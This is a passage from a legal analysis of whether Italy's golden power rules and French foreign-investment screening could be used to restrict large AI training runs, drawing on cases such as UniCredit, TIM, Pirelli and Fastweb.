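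In all these cases, the company or its shareholders took a legal step involving someone else, such as a partner, licensee or investor. None was about a company that only changed how it used its own equipment.

Companies seem less certain about resolutions than about share purchases. In 2025, resolutions made up 37 percent of the requests for an advance opinion, about twice their share of full notifications.

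### A data centre that switches to training

Suppose an Italian company with only Italian shareholders owns a data centre near Milan. It rents the servers to other businesses, which run their websites and booking systems on them. The board resolves to end these contracts within six months and to use the whole site to train a large general-purpose model. The government could veto the resolution under Article 2 if all of the following were true:

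1. The data centre is a strategic asset.
2. The company has adopted a resolution, act or operation.
3. The resolution changes the intended use of the data centre.
4. The result is an exceptional situation that no sector-specific law regulates.
5. That situation seriously threatens networks, facilities or the continuity of supplies.

The company has clearly adopted a resolution. It is less certain that the data centre is a strategic asset, because renting out servers does not by itself make a company strategic. The government's case would be stronger if hospitals or public offices depended on the site, or if the site held sensitive personal data on at least 300,000 people. The future model cannot be the strategic asset, because it does not exist when the board votes. If the company planned to train the model on its customers' data, the government could argue that the use of the data was changing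 too.

The ordinary meaning of *destinazione* supports the government's reading of "change of use". Italian planning law uses the same word for a building's purpose, and an owner who turns a flat into an office changes its *destinazione* without selling anything. Article 2 also mentions intended use separately from ownership, control and availability, which would be pointless if an asset had to change hands before its use could change.

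The company would answer that the site processes data both before and after the resolution, and that only the customer changes. It could point out that the same sentence of paragraph 2-bis also covers corporate purpose, dissolution and the articles of association, which concern a company's basic structure and not its daily operations. It could add that data centres constantly move machines between tasks, and that if each move were a change of use, the government would have the general control over business that the Council of State refused to give it in the Cedacri case.

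The government probably has the better argument if the company converts the whole site and stops serving outside customers, because the facility's function then changes for everyone who relied on it. The argument is much weaker if the company moves a tenth of its servers to training. No Italian court has ruled on either situation.

The threat is harder to establish. If hospitals would lose the systems they run on these servers, the government can point to the continuity of supplies, which Article 2 expressly protects. But it would usually be enough to impose a condition that the company keep the hospitals' servers running until the hospitals found another provider. The company could still train its model on the rest.

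If the government objects to the model itself, it has to explain how the model threatens networks or supplies. It could argue that a model able to carry out cyberattacks endangers network security. The company would reply that the EU's AI Act already regulates general-purpose models with systemic risk, so sector-specific law already covers the situation. The government might respond that the AI Act covers the duties of model developers, not the conversion of a data centre. This response weakens the government's case, because the conversion is dangerous only because of the model.

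Even a successful veto would stop training only at the Milan data centre. The company could rent machines elsewhere, in Italy or abroad, and the resolution to do so would not change the use of the data centre.

### A training run that needs no new resolution

Suppose a laboratory has built its own cluster for training AI models. Its articles of association already give AI development as its purpose, and in January its board approved a budget for the year. In September, within that budget, the head of research launches a training run ten times larger than any before it.

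Article 1 covers decisions of the shareholders' meeting and the board, so it would not apply even if the laboratory worked for the armed forces. Article 2 is wider. It covers any resolution, act or operation that the company adopts, and a senior manager can act for the company. But the Italian word *operazione* usually means a business transaction in this context. UNCTAD's translation uses "operation" in one paragraph of Article 2 and "transaction" in the next. A company that starts a computation on its own machines is not making a transaction in any usual sense.

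Even if the launch counted as an act of the company, it would not change the use of the cluster, because the machines trained models before September and still do. Article 2 does not mention scale, and the new model has no earlier use that the run could change. The January budget does not help the government either, because it paid only for the cluster's existing use.

The argument for applying the clause to training itself is strongest when the laboratory retrains a model it already owns. Suppose it has a strategic model for detecting intrusions into computer networks and decides to retrain it to carry them out. The model is an existing asset, and its intended use changes. A court that interprets the law strictly might still say that the laboratory is making a new product and leaving the old one as it was.

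The government can open a case on its own initiative only if the company has failed to make a required notification. An ordinary training run doesn't require one, so the government would have to wait until the laboratory took a step that does, such as issuing shares to an American investor or selling its technology outside the EU. A laboratory with enough cash and its own computers can delay such steps until the run is over.

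The "intended use" clause could also hinder a laboratory that wanted to halt AI development voluntarily. If its board decided to stop training for safety reasons and rent the cluster out for web hosting, it would be changing the intended use of a strategic asset and would have to notify the government. It would also have to notify the government of a decision to dissolve the company. To keep the technology in Italy, the government could veto either decision if the threat test were met, although the veto would not oblige anyone to start another training run.

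## Italy's control of purchasing plans, from 5G to possible use for AI

Under Article 1-bis of Decree-Law 21 of 2012, telecom operators in Italy must tell the government each year what they plan to buy for their 5G networks, and the government can reject these plans. It can also extend this system by decree to other technologies relevant to cybersecurity. It does not appear to have done so yet, but it could try to include the chips and cloud services that AI companies buy or rent when they need more computers for training.

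### From single contracts to annual plans

The golden power first applied to contracts in March 2019, when Italy added Article 1-bis, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri. Operators initially had to report each 5G contract with a supplier from outside the EU. ANSA (2019) reported that Giuseppe Conte's second government used the power that September as its first major economic measure. China's foreign ministry responded by asking Italy for fair conditions for Chinese businesses.

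In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, an emergency decree replaced these reports with an annual plan. The plan must list equipment of any origin (Euronews, 2022), so even an operator that buys only from Swedish and Finnish suppliers has to file one. The requirement applies to buyers of any nationality. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Italian National Security and Investment Control Regime* (2026), only Italian public bodies and their subsidiaries are exempt.

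The government has 30 days to decide on a plan. It can add 20 days for technical questions and another 20 in especially complex cases. The deadline is also paused once while the operator answers questions and once while third parties do. If everyone answers on time, a review can last about 100 days. If the government misses the deadline, the plan counts as approved. Operators can update their plans every four months.

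The Council of Ministers can approve the plan, approve it with conditions or veto it. It can also approve only part of the plan, or approve it for a limited period and set a deadline for replacing certain equipment. It must choose conditions if they are enough to protect the essential interests of defence and national security.

### The plans filed in 2025

Operators filed 26 plans and updates in 2025, up from 19 the year before. The government vetoed none of them. It approved 15 with conditions and 6 without, though it added recommendations to 3 of those 6. The other 5 fell outside the law.

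The government imposes conditions on purchasing plans much more often than in other golden power cases. It did so for 15 of the 21 plans that the law covered, or 71 percent, compared with about 7 percent of the covered notifications under Articles 1 and 2. In 13 of the 15 cases, it extended conditions that it had attached to the operator's earlier plans.

TIM, for example, submitted its purchasing plan for 2025, and officials asked for more information. They then extended the deadline so they could look for weaknesses that could endanger the network or the data passing through it. They concluded that the plan mostly continued earlier ones and that the remaining purchases raised no concerns. On 2 October 2025 the government approved the plan and extended the existing conditions, which a committee of several ministries monitors.

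The duty also applies to companies whose main business is not telecoms. Coop Italia, which belongs to a supermarket cooperative, filed a plan to bring 5G to its mobile service, CoopVoce. The government imposed conditions to secure the infrastructure Coop planned to build.

### The veto of Fastweb's contract with Huawei

The best-known refusal came in October 2020, under the older rules. Fastweb, then Swisscom's Italian unit, wanted Huawei to supply its 5G core network, the central part that processes the most sensitive data. A senior government source told Fonte and Pollina of Reuters, "The government has vetoed the operation, asking Fastweb to diversify its suppliers." This was Italy's first veto of a 5G core agreement with Huawei, according to Telecompaper's *Italian government blocks Fastweb-Huawei 5G deal* (2020). The Italian magazine Formiche described the ban as temporary, lasting until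 Fastweb clarified its development strategy.

The next government let Vodafone buy Huawei equipment, with conditions. These included limits on Huawei's remote access to fix faults, according to *Reports*, a blog post from the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc.

In both cases the government was worried about the supplier. Fastweb could still build a 5G network with another company's equipment. Changing the supplier would not halt AI training, because the laboratory could train the same model on anyone's chips. To halt training, the government would have to refuse the purchase whoever the seller was.

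### The clause that allows an extension

Paragraph 1 of Article 1-bis classifies 5G services as strategic and allows the government to add other "services, goods, relationships, activities, and technologies relevant to cybersecurity", in UNCTAD's translation. The Italian text, reproduced in Corriere Comunicazioni's *Ridefinizione dei poteri speciali in materia di comunicazione elettronica a banda larga* (2022), expressly includes cloud technology among these (*ivi inclusi quelli relativi alla tecnologia cloud*).

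The government can make this extension without a new law. The prime minister issues a decree in agreement with the ministers concerned, after consulting the national cybersecurity agency. Parliamentary committees have thirty days to give an opinion, but the government can adopt the decree without one.

When the clause was new, DLA Piper (2022) explained that the government would still have to name the additional technologies in future decrees. It seems not to have issued one by the end of June 2026. Its report to parliament that month treats Article 1-bis as a 5G power throughout, mentions no such decree in its history of the law, and counts cloud computing and AI under Article 2. Law 4 of 2026 did not change this, because its amendments concern Article 2 (DLA Piper, *‘Transition 5.0’ Decree (Decree Law No. 175/2025) amends Italian FDI legislation*, 2026).

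Italy also used Article 2 to review the French company Météore Holding's purchase of several Atos group companies, including the one that manages Leonardo, a supercomputer in the EU's shared research network. In January 2026 the Italian government imposed conditions to keep Leonardo and its research programmes running, protect the know-how behind it and avoid depending on others for the technology.

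### What a plan for AI compute would contain

To extend the system to AI, the government would first have to designate an activity, such as training large models or operating large AI clusters. Companies would then have to report what they intended to buy for that activity. The table shows what a laboratory might report if it owned 2,000 AI processors and wanted 10,000.

| What the law requires | What the laboratory might write |
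|---|---|
| Sector and identity of the buyer | AI training; the company's name and details |
| Purchasing programme | 8,000 processors, network equipment and six months of rented cloud capacity |
| Suppliers, including potential ones | A chip maker, a server manufacturer and two competing cloud providers |
| Description of the goods and services | Processor models, storage, cooling and maintenance |
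| Current contracts and development prospects | 2,000 processors installed, 10,000 expected by December |
| Compliance with earlier conditions | For example, who may access the machines remotely |
| Security checks | Any results from the national centre that tests equipment for weaknesses |

Officials could use such a plan to estimate how large a model the laboratory could train. If each processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the laboratory achieves 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 processors would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would reach the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

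The plan would not show whether the laboratory intended to train a model of that size, because the laboratory could use the same machines to answer customers' questions. But Article 1-bis allows the government to add to the plan's required contents by decree, so it could require a list of planned training runs. The government could also exempt small purchases, which would spare universities and most start-ups.

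Rented computers would count as well, because the article covers goods and services that a company acquires "under any title". An Italian laboratory that rented machines in Sweden would probably have to report the contract too, since the duty falls on the buyer and the text does not restrict the supplier's location. The reporting duty would therefore close one of the gaps in the veto over company decisions.

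AI companies would probably object, as telecom operators did in 2022. The operators' lobby group, Asstel, argued that companies could hardly answer detailed technical questions while still planning their purchases, and that suspending a review over missing information would create a deadlock. The March 2022 decree required a detailed description with technical specifications, but the version in force in July 2024 requires only a description. AI laboratories that rent cloud capacity at short notice would find it even harder to plan a year ahead. They also could not ask for an advance opinion on whether a purchase was covered, because that procedure does not currently apply to Article 1-bis.

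### Whether large training runs are relevant to cybersecurity

Article 1-bis does not define cybersecurity, but the Senato della Repubblica cites a 2018 decree that defined the security of networks and information systems as their ability to resist actions that compromise data or the services that depend on them. A large AI cluster needs this kind of protection, since an intruder could steal model weights or tamper with training data. The government could therefore list AI clusters for much the same reason as 5G networks. That reason would support conditions on how a laboratory secures its machines, but hardly a ban on training.

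To justify a ban, the government would have to argue that the finished model would endanger other people's networks. The argument is plausible for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and the clause covers "activities" as well as equipment. The laboratory could answer that a general model also learns law, chemistry and French, and that companies can use its ability to find flaws to repair their own software. It could add that if every activity that might help a hacker were relevant to cybersecurity, the government could demand purchasing plans from makers of ordinary programming tools.

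The clause fits other dangers poorly. The danger that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, has little to do with networks. Italian cybersecurity law defines harm to national security broadly, including damage to the country's scientific and industrial interests. However, as reproduced in Diritto Bancario's *Testo coordinato decreto legge 14 giugno 2021 n. 82*, the definition covers only harm that results from the interruption or compromise of an essential state function or service. The definition does not govern Article 1-bis directly, but a laboratory could cite it to show what Italian law usually means by a cyber threat.

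Even after listing AI compute, the government would need a reason to veto a particular plan. Unlike Article 2, Article 1-bis does not require an exceptional situation that sector-specific laws leave unregulated, so the AI Act would be less of an obstacle. But Article 1-bis directs officials to look for weaknesses in networks and in the data that pass through them, and a well-secured cluster may have none. Before vetoing a plan, the government must also take into account "the need not to slow down the development of 5G technology or other technologies". A veto meant to slow AI down would be hard to reconcile with that instruction, although the government only has to weigh that need against national security.

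The government could probably extend the system to AI clusters and impose security conditions on them. It would be much less likely to win in court if it vetoed a purchase only because the resulting model might be too capable.

### Hardware that is already installed

Suppose the government extends Article 1-bis to AI in March, and in April a laboratory begins a training run that will last until July, using 10,000 processors it bought the previous year. The laboratory doesn't have to file a plan for this run, because the duty applies to companies that intend to acquire something and the run requires no new purchases. Even if the laboratory files a plan for later purchases and the government vetoes it, the April run continues.

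Under the 2022 reform, operators had to include in their first plan full information on 5G contracts that the government had already authorised, but those authorisations remained in force. This suggests that an AI laboratory might similarly have to describe its existing cluster without needing permission to keep it.

The power to set a replacement deadline might apply to installed machines, because the government must consider the equipment's age and how long it would take to replace. But the government can only require that certain goods or services be replaced. It could perhaps make an AI laboratory exchange one supplier's processors for another's, which would be expensive and interrupt the work, but the laboratory could then resume training.

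Laboratories that rent computing power are more exposed to a government refusal than those that own their machines. If a cloud contract expires two months before a training run ends, the laboratory needs an extension or a new contract, which it would have to include in its plan. A refusal could stop the run, at least until the laboratory found other machines it was allowed to use. Laboratories that own their machines depend on the government less, but they still buy spare parts and maintenance, which the article also covers. Refusing those purchases would degrade a cluster over months.

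The government would also have trouble acting by surprise, because it would have to send the draft decree to parliamentary committees before adopting it, which would give laboratories time to buy hardware early. The fines, which can reach 3 percent of turnover, might not deter a young company. A laboratory with €10 million in revenue would risk at most €300,000, even if it had spent €1 billion on processors. An order to reverse the purchase at the laboratory's own expense would be a greater threat.

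Paragraph 7 allows the government to restrict operations as well as purchases. If an operator violates the conditions of its approval, the coordination group can propose that the cabinet revoke the approval and prohibit activities needed to run the network. If the government extended the article to AI clusters, such a ban could cover the operation of a whole cluster, including older machines. The paragraph also mentions "any other circumstance capable of affecting the approval measure", so the government might argue that it could act without a violation, for instance if officials learned that the laboratory's latest model had broken into other companies' systems. A court might well hesitate to accept such a severe measure on such vague wording. The provision also applies only to approved plans, so a laboratory that had bought everything it needed before the extension, including spare parts,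 would have no approval for the government to revoke.

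## Conditions that govern a firm after approval

A condition attached to an Italian approval can bind a company for years after the deal closes, and it can cover ordinary business decisions that would never trigger a review by themselves. A bank does not need the government's permission to make a loan, for example, but the conditions Italy set in 2025 for UniCredit's takeover of another bank would have governed how much UniCredit lent. An AI laboratory does not need permission to start a training run either, so a condition on an earlier investment might be the Italian government's best way to limit one.

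### How the government enforces a condition

The Italian government frequently bases its conditions on commitments that the parties propose during the review, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri. The decree then names who must comply, which is usually the buyer but can also be the target company or its other shareholders. When the Chinese online retailer JD.com wanted to buy into Ceconomy, the German owner of the MediaMarkt electronics shops, Italy imposed conditions on three Italian subsidiaries that handle customers' data. In the merger of the energy contractors Saipem and Subsea7, the conditions bound both companies and three of their shareholders. A limit on AI training would have to name the laboratory itself, since a minority investor cannot promise what the laboratory's engineers will do.

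A ministry usually monitors compliance. In some cases, a committee in the prime minister's office does so, with members from several ministries and the national cybersecurity agency. A ministry can also get help from specialists; the environment ministry, for instance, may call on the customs agency to check the conditions on the sale of the fuel company Italiana Petroli. Companies normally have to report on their compliance, often once or twice a year, or whenever a specified event occurs. For an AI laboratory, that event could be the decision to start a training run above a certain size.

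The fine for breaching a condition can reach twice the value of the deal and cannot be less than 1 percent of the combined turnover of the companies involved, according to Andersen. Such a fine is a far greater threat to a young laboratory than the fines for 5G purchasing plans, which depend on turnover. If a fund paid €400 million for a stake in a laboratory with €10 million in revenue, the fine could reach €800 million.

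Resolutions and acts that breach a condition are also void. This works well against a merger, which is only an agreement until the parties carry it out, but less well against a training run, because the model still exists even if the board's decision to train it was void. The government might order the laboratory to restore the earlier situation, which would presumably mean deleting the weights, but it could hardly be certain that no copies remained.

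The conditions on a deal can change. In August 2025 the government imposed conditions by decree on the Hong Kong company Luminovo, which was buying the aluminium producer Carcano. The parties then altered the deal and notified the government again, and in January 2026 the government replaced the decree with a new one.

### What conditions usually require

The annual report to parliament classifies the conditions that the government imposed on deals and company decisions in 2025. The figures do not include 5G plans.

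| Purpose of the condition | Share of all conditions |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | 19% |
| Protection of know-how and technology | 19% |
| Continuity of the company's activity | 19% |
| Periodic reports | 16% |
| Protection of research and development | 9% |
| Organisation and governance | 6% |
| Protection of sensitive information | 6% |
| Reports on specific events | 6% |

Most of these conditions keep a strategic activity going. When an Indian company bought control of the medicine maker Latina Pharma, the government wanted to ensure that the factory kept producing antibiotics and cancer drugs. When a Cayman Islands company bought a majority of EuroGroup Laminations, which makes parts for electric motors, the government feared that the new owner would move production and research outside the EU. Even the conditions on the Atos companies, the 2025 case closest to AI compute, were meant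 to keep the Leonardo supercomputer's research programmes running.

The conditions on research and development have the same purpose, which is to protect the future of a strategic activity as well as its present output. If the government told a laboratory to train less, it would be using conditions for almost the opposite purpose. The law doesn't forbid this, but a laboratory could point out that no earlier case resembles it.

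Since December 2022, a company in Italy that has notified a deal and then received a veto or conditions can also get priority access to certain public funds (Garofoli 2026, *Il golden power nell’età della competizione globale*). Roberto Garofoli, an administrative judge who handled golden power cases as an undersecretary in Mario Draghi's government, argues that the state should not lose interest in a company after blocking its sale.

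### Conditions on who runs the company

A small group of conditions concerns how a company makes decisions, and these could affect AI training without mentioning it.

When Vivendi became TIM's dominant shareholder in 2017, the Italian government imposed two sets of conditions by decree. The October decree required TIM and two of its subsidiaries, the cable operator Sparkle and the encryption company Telsy, to put a director with Italian citizenship and security clearance in charge of security. The November decree required plans for developing and maintaining the telephone network.

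TIM asked the government to withdraw the conditions, and the government refused in July 2018. The company's legal challenge took until May 2025, when the Council of State advised rejecting it. The judges said they could overturn such conditions for procedural errors or obvious unreasonableness, but not merely because the government's assessment was debatable. Three months later, when TIM notified the sale of Sparkle, the government issued new conditions, partly to tidy up those from October 2017. By then, the original conditions had applied for almost eight years.

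The government used similar conditions at Pirelli in 2023, when the tyre maker's shareholders were renewing their agreement on how to run the company. It barred Sinochem, the largest shareholder, from directing Pirelli's business, and let the Italian shareholder Camfin choose the chief executive. Certain strategic decisions also needed approval from four fifths of the directors. The decree of 9 April 2026 continued these protections and strengthened Camfin's role. This time Sinochem had also told the government that it wanted to change how Pirelli appointed its directors.

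If an AI laboratory's ten-member board needed a four-fifths majority, or eight votes, to approve any training run above a certain size, three directors could block one. The government would not have to forbid anything itself, but it would depend on those three directors being more cautious than their colleagues. A rule designed to limit a foreign shareholder's influence does not guarantee that.

On 24 December 2025 the Italian government approved a plan by the American investment firm Advent to buy about 39 percent of Tinexta and then make an offer for the rest. Tinexta provides cybersecurity and other digital services, some of them to public authorities. The approval carries conditions that bind Advent, its acquisition company and the Italian fund manager Nextalia. They are meant to protect Tinexta's technology, make sure that it fulfils its public contracts and keep it in strategic national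 and European programmes. The government required a trust, an arrangement in which a trustee holds assets or exercises rights for a stated purpose. The trust was based partly on commitments from the parties.

A trustee in an AI laboratory could hold the foreign investor's votes on security matters, or keep the only credentials for exporting model weights. The trustee could stop a training run only if the terms of the trust allowed it to, for example by requiring its consent before the laboratory used more than a certain number of processors.

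### The UniCredit case

In November 2024 UniCredit, one of Italy's two largest banks, offered its own shares in exchange for all the shares of its smaller rival Banco BPM. This was the first time the government used the golden power on a takeover of one Italian bank by another. The finance ministry led the review. The coordination group heard from associations of manufacturers, shopkeepers and craft businesses, and consulted the central bank, the competition authority and the stock market regulator.

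On 18 April 2025 the government approved the takeover on these conditions:

- UniCredit had to maintain the existing ratio of loans to deposits for five years.
- It could not reduce the two banks' project finance, which is lending for projects such as power plants that repay it from their own income. This condition had no end date.
- Anima, the fund manager in Banco BPM's group, had to keep the same share of its investments in Italian securities, and UniCredit had to support its development.
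- UniCredit had to end all its activities in Russia within nine months, including deposits, loans, the sale of investment funds and cross-border lending.

The lending condition shows how closely a decree can govern day-to-day business. A bank with €100 billion in deposits and €80 billion in loans has a loan-to-deposit ratio of 80 percent. If its deposits grow to €110 billion, it has to raise its loans to €88 billion to keep that ratio. It does so through thousands of separate loan decisions, none of which the golden power would cover without the takeover.

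The Russian condition is the most important one for AI because the government used a deal in Italy to demand that the buyer end an existing business abroad. UniCredit had owned a bank in Russia for many years. That bank was not part of what it was buying from Banco BPM, and UniCredit would have kept it without the takeover. The government may have been worried that savings collected by Banco BPM would support a group still active in Russia.

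UniCredit challenged the decree. On 12 July 2025 the Lazio administrative court upheld it except for how long two of the conditions would last (judgment 13748/2025). The court said the government should have studied the data for the bank's business plan before setting the lending condition at five years. It found the project finance condition unlawful because it had no time limit. The government could set new periods for both, but it had to reassess them and discuss them with UniCredit.

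The court accepted the other conditions, including the one on Russia. It held that the rules for Anima protected national savings without interfering in how UniCredit managed its business. It also set out three requirements for using the golden power on a merger in addition to the checks by competition authorities:

1. There is a threat to a primary interest of the state, such as national security.
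2. No other legal instrument can achieve the same purpose.
3. The intervention is suitable and proportionate, both to the facts and to its purpose.

The judges added that the government cannot use the golden power for purely economic reasons, but can intervene in a financial deal that endangers security. They counted the protection of savings and of credit for families and small companies as part of security. This broad view of security makes the first requirement fairly easy to meet.

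UniCredit withdrew its offer on 22 July 2025, ten days after the judgment. The conditions no longer applied, so the decree did not force the bank out of Russia. UniCredit still appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, but abandoned the appeal on 9 April 2026, and the court closed the case on 28 May. The first judgment therefore stands, and the Council of State has not decided whether the government may order a company to end an existing business as a condition of a takeover.

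### The European Commission's challenge and Law 4 of 2026

The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy with a letter of formal notice on 21 November 2025. *Golden Power reform in the financial sector* (Merola, Rosi and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm BonelliErede, describes the letter's two objections. The Commission feared that Italy could intervene in banking for economic reasons unrelated to security, and that it was encroaching on the powers of the European Central Bank, which alone authorises and supervises large banks in the euro area. The condition on Russia is an example of this overlap, since the European Central Bank had already told UniCredit in 2024 to reduce its business there.

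Italy responded with Law 4 of January 2026, which added economic and financial security to the grounds for intervention. The law also requires the government to wait for the European authorities when they must approve a financial deal. It counts banking supervision and merger control as sector-specific rules, and if those rules already protect the state's essential interests, the government has no reason to intervene.

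The reference to economic security seems to widen the government's powers, while the other two changes narrow them. Garofoli argues that economic security still cannot include industrial policy or support for competitiveness, because EU law does not accept purely economic reasons for restricting investment. He thinks the golden power should protect strategic assets without directing the economy. Merola and colleagues expect that the time between signing and completing a financial deal could more than double, now that the reviews run one after the other.

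The Commission has not accepted the reform so far. On 1 December 2026 it was still examining the reply Italy had sent in January, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*. A separate EU procedure on the April 2025 conditions was also still open. The day before, a Commission spokesperson had promised to use "every tool available, including enforcement actions" against barriers to mergers, according to The News International's *EU commission promises ‘enforcement actions’ against Italy* (2026).

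The outcome matters for AI because the EU's AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, much as EU law makes the European Central Bank responsible for large banks. If Italy limited the training of such a model, the Commission could object that Italy was again doing the work of an EU authority. Italy would have a better answer than in the banking case, since the AI Act leaves member states responsible for national security. But it would have to show that its concern was national security rather than the general safety of the model, which the Act already covers.

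### Whether a condition could limit training

Suppose an Italian laboratory wants to sell 30 percent of its shares to an American fund for €400 million. The laboratory plans to spend €300 million of this on training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The government approves the investment on condition that for two years the laboratory trains no model with more than 10²⁵ operations unless the cybersecurity agency first confirms that the weights are safe from theft.

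A government can impose the condition only if a deal triggers a review, as the American fund's purchase does. That one review would be enough for the condition to cover two years of training decisions, none of which the government could review separately.

The condition must also address a risk that comes from the deal, which the government would find hardest to show. The laboratory would say that the model is equally dangerous whoever owns the shares. The government could answer that the laboratory cannot afford the training run without the fund's money, so the deal makes the danger possible. That is true in this example, but the laboratory could reply that an Italian bank could lend it the same €300 million without any review, in which case the danger would come from the money, whatever the investor's nationality.

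The government's argument is stronger if it concerns theft or foreign access. A shareholder with 30 percent may gain a seat on the board and learn how the laboratory works, and a more capable model would be more valuable to anyone who obtained it through the fund. This would justify delaying the training run until the laboratory had secured its systems, but not stopping it after that.

In the UniCredit judgment, the court let the government demand an end to business in Russia that the takeover had not created. The government could therefore argue that a condition may cover existing activities if the deal would make them more dangerous. The laboratory could answer that Russia was a special case, because the EU had imposed sanctions on it and supervisors already wanted banks to leave. It could also cite the Manta judgment and argue that a low cap restricts its whole business instead of blocking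 an individual act.

If the court applied its UniCredit requirements to AI, the government would also have to show that no other law could achieve the same purpose. The obvious candidate is the AI Act, which already requires companies to assess the risks of their most capable models and protect them against theft. The government could reply that these duties do not allow it to delay a particular training run on grounds of national security.

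A cap on training would in one respect be easier to defend than the conditions on UniCredit. The Commission suspects that Italy used security as a pretext for steering credit to Italian borrowers, but a cap has no obvious economic benefit for Italy, which may even lose an important company as a result. The Commission would again suspect an economic motive if the government restricted one laboratory while subsidising its Italian competitor.

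Even if the cap addresses a real risk, its size and length must be proportionate. After the UniCredit judgment, the government would need evidence for choosing two years, and a cap with no end date would probably fail. A fixed number of operations also becomes outdated. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, the laboratory could after two years use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ at the start. The cap would then no longer prevent the kind of model that had worried the government. A review every six months would help with this and make the condition easier to defend.

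The court would also consider whether a milder condition would be enough. Most of the milder ones have closer precedents in Italian practice:

| Possible condition | Closest Italian precedent | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Report every large run in advance | Reports on specific events | Officials learn about the run but cannot stop it |
| Put a security-cleared director in charge of protecting the weights | TIM, 2017 | Usually none, but weak security could delay a run |
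| Require four fifths of the board to approve each large run | Pirelli, 2023 | A minority of directors can block a run |
| Delay large runs until the weights are secure | None; UniCredit's Russian condition also set a deadline | Stops large runs for a limited time |
| Cap the size of runs for two years | None; UniCredit's lending condition also set a figure for several years | Stops the largest runs but allows others |
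| Ban all training indefinitely | None | Stops development, but would very probably be unlawful |

The delay until the weights are secure seems the most defensible of the conditions that would stop a run, because it is clearly linked to the foreign investor and the laboratory can end it by improving its security. Judges have also been reluctant to replace the government's assessment with their own, as the Council of State showed in its 2025 opinions on TIM. The two-year cap would be harder to justify, and Italy would have to defend it in Brussels as well as in Rome.

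A condition could at least cover the laboratory's work abroad. Unlike a veto over the use of one data centre, it binds the company itself, and the condition on Russia concerned business outside Italy. The government could therefore forbid the laboratory to train a model above the cap in any country, and forbid the fund to move the project to another company it controls. Compliance would be difficult to check, since Italian officials cannot inspect a data centre in Sweden, for example, without help.

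The laboratory can avoid these conditions by giving up the deal, as UniCredit did, if it can pay for the training run another way. The government therefore has the most influence over laboratories that urgently need foreign capital, which are not necessarily the ones with the most dangerous models.

The government also has to think of the condition before it approves the investment. If it approved the fund's investment without conditions in March and became worried about the laboratory's plans in September, it could not simply add a cap to the old approval. It changed the conditions for TIM and Carcano only after the companies had notified it of something new. A cautious government might therefore require every laboratory with a new foreign investor to report large runs in advance and wait for a short security check before starting them. It could then delay a run years later, even if nobody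 was buying shares at the time.

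## What the French minister can order

If a foreign investor buys into a sensitive French company without permission, or breaks the conditions of a permission, the minister for the economy can appoint a representative inside the company who can block its decisions. Otherwise, a French AI laboratory can approve a budget or start a training run without telling the government, even if foreigners own most of its shares, because France has no equivalent of the Italian veto over company decisions.

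### Investments that need authorisation

Under the Monetary and Financial Code, a foreign investor needs the minister's authorisation to take control of a company with a sensitive activity in France, or to buy all or part of one of its business lines. Early AI research counts as sensitive if it could later be used in defence, energy supply or another sensitive field. Since 2024 the rule has also covered takeovers of foreign companies with a registered establishment in France, according to *Lignes directrices relatives au contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (2025), guidelines from the Direction générale du Trésor, the economy ministry department that conducts the reviews.

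Investors from outside the European Economic Area also need authorisation to cross a voting threshold. The government cut the general threshold from 25 to 10 percent in August 2026, according to Euronews' *France tightens checks on foreign purchases of 'sensitive' firms* (2026). The prime minister's office wanted to guard against "opportunistic" non-European stakes in French companies (Boursorama's *Défense, cybersécurité, IA* (2026)). An American fund that wants 15 percent of Mistral would therefore probably need approval now, but would not have needed it in July.

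An investor can control a company without holding a majority of the votes. French law presumes that an investor with more than 40 percent of the votes has control if nobody else holds more. The Direction générale du Trésor may also find that a minority shareholder has joint control if it can veto the budget or the business plan. If ASML had such vetoes at Mistral, even its 11 percent stake might count as control.

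A patent can count as part of a line of business, as can a non-exclusive licence to one, or a single asset essential to the sensitive activity. A foreign company that bought a laboratory's model weights might therefore need authorisation. Reorganisations within a corporate group are usually exempt, but not if their purpose is to move a sensitive activity abroad.

Several common ways of paying for a training run need no authorisation. A foreign parent that already controls a French laboratory can put in more money, and a foreign company can found a new laboratory in France. A foreign bank can lend against a pledge of shares, as long as it never becomes their owner (McDermott's *Foreign investment in France*). Convertible loans, which the lender can later exchange for shares, come under review only once the exchange is certain. A laboratory could take such a loan from an American fund and finish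 the training run before the fund had to ask for approval.

The minister also considers only what the company does on the date of the investment. If an American investor bought a French games studio in 2023 and the studio began training large models in 2026, the purchase would not become reviewable. In Italy, by contrast, Pirelli came under the golden power after Sinochem had already invested.

### Conditions and refusals

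French authorities received 418 filings in 2025, according to *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, the law firm Gide's summary of the Treasury's latest annual report. They issued 323 decisions and found that 167 of the cases fell within the law. They attached conditions to 49 percent of those, compared with 54 percent in 2024 and 44 percent in 2023. Across the EU, governments attached conditions to 9 percent of the cases they formally screened in 2025. Research on critical technologies, a category that covers AI and nine other fields, accounted for 11 percent of French authorisations.

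French conditions mainly serve four purposes under Article R151-8:

1. keeping the sensitive activity secure and running in France
2. keeping the company's know-how and preventing others from capturing it
3. adapting the company's internal organisation and governance, and how the investor uses its rights
4. keeping the authorities informed

The minister can also require the investor to sell some of its shares, or a sensitive line of business, to a buyer that the minister approves. Conditions may last a few years or for as long as the investor keeps its stake. Officials can check compliance on site, and a senior manager at the company usually acts as their contact.

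A limit on training would fit the third purpose best. The minister could require the laboratory to change its articles of association before the deal closes, so that a French director with security clearance must approve every large training run. The minister can also require the investor to ask the authorities for permission before taking certain steps. The word "mainly" in Article R151-8 leaves some room for other purposes, but the first purpose on the list is to keep the activity going, so a condition that stopped the activity would be unusual.

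Any conditions the minister sets must ensure that "the planned investment does not undermine the national interests", according to French Business Law's translation of *Article L151-3*. These interests are the exercise of public authority, public order, public security and national defence. The minister, much like the Italian government, would therefore have to explain why the foreign investment, and not only the model, is dangerous.

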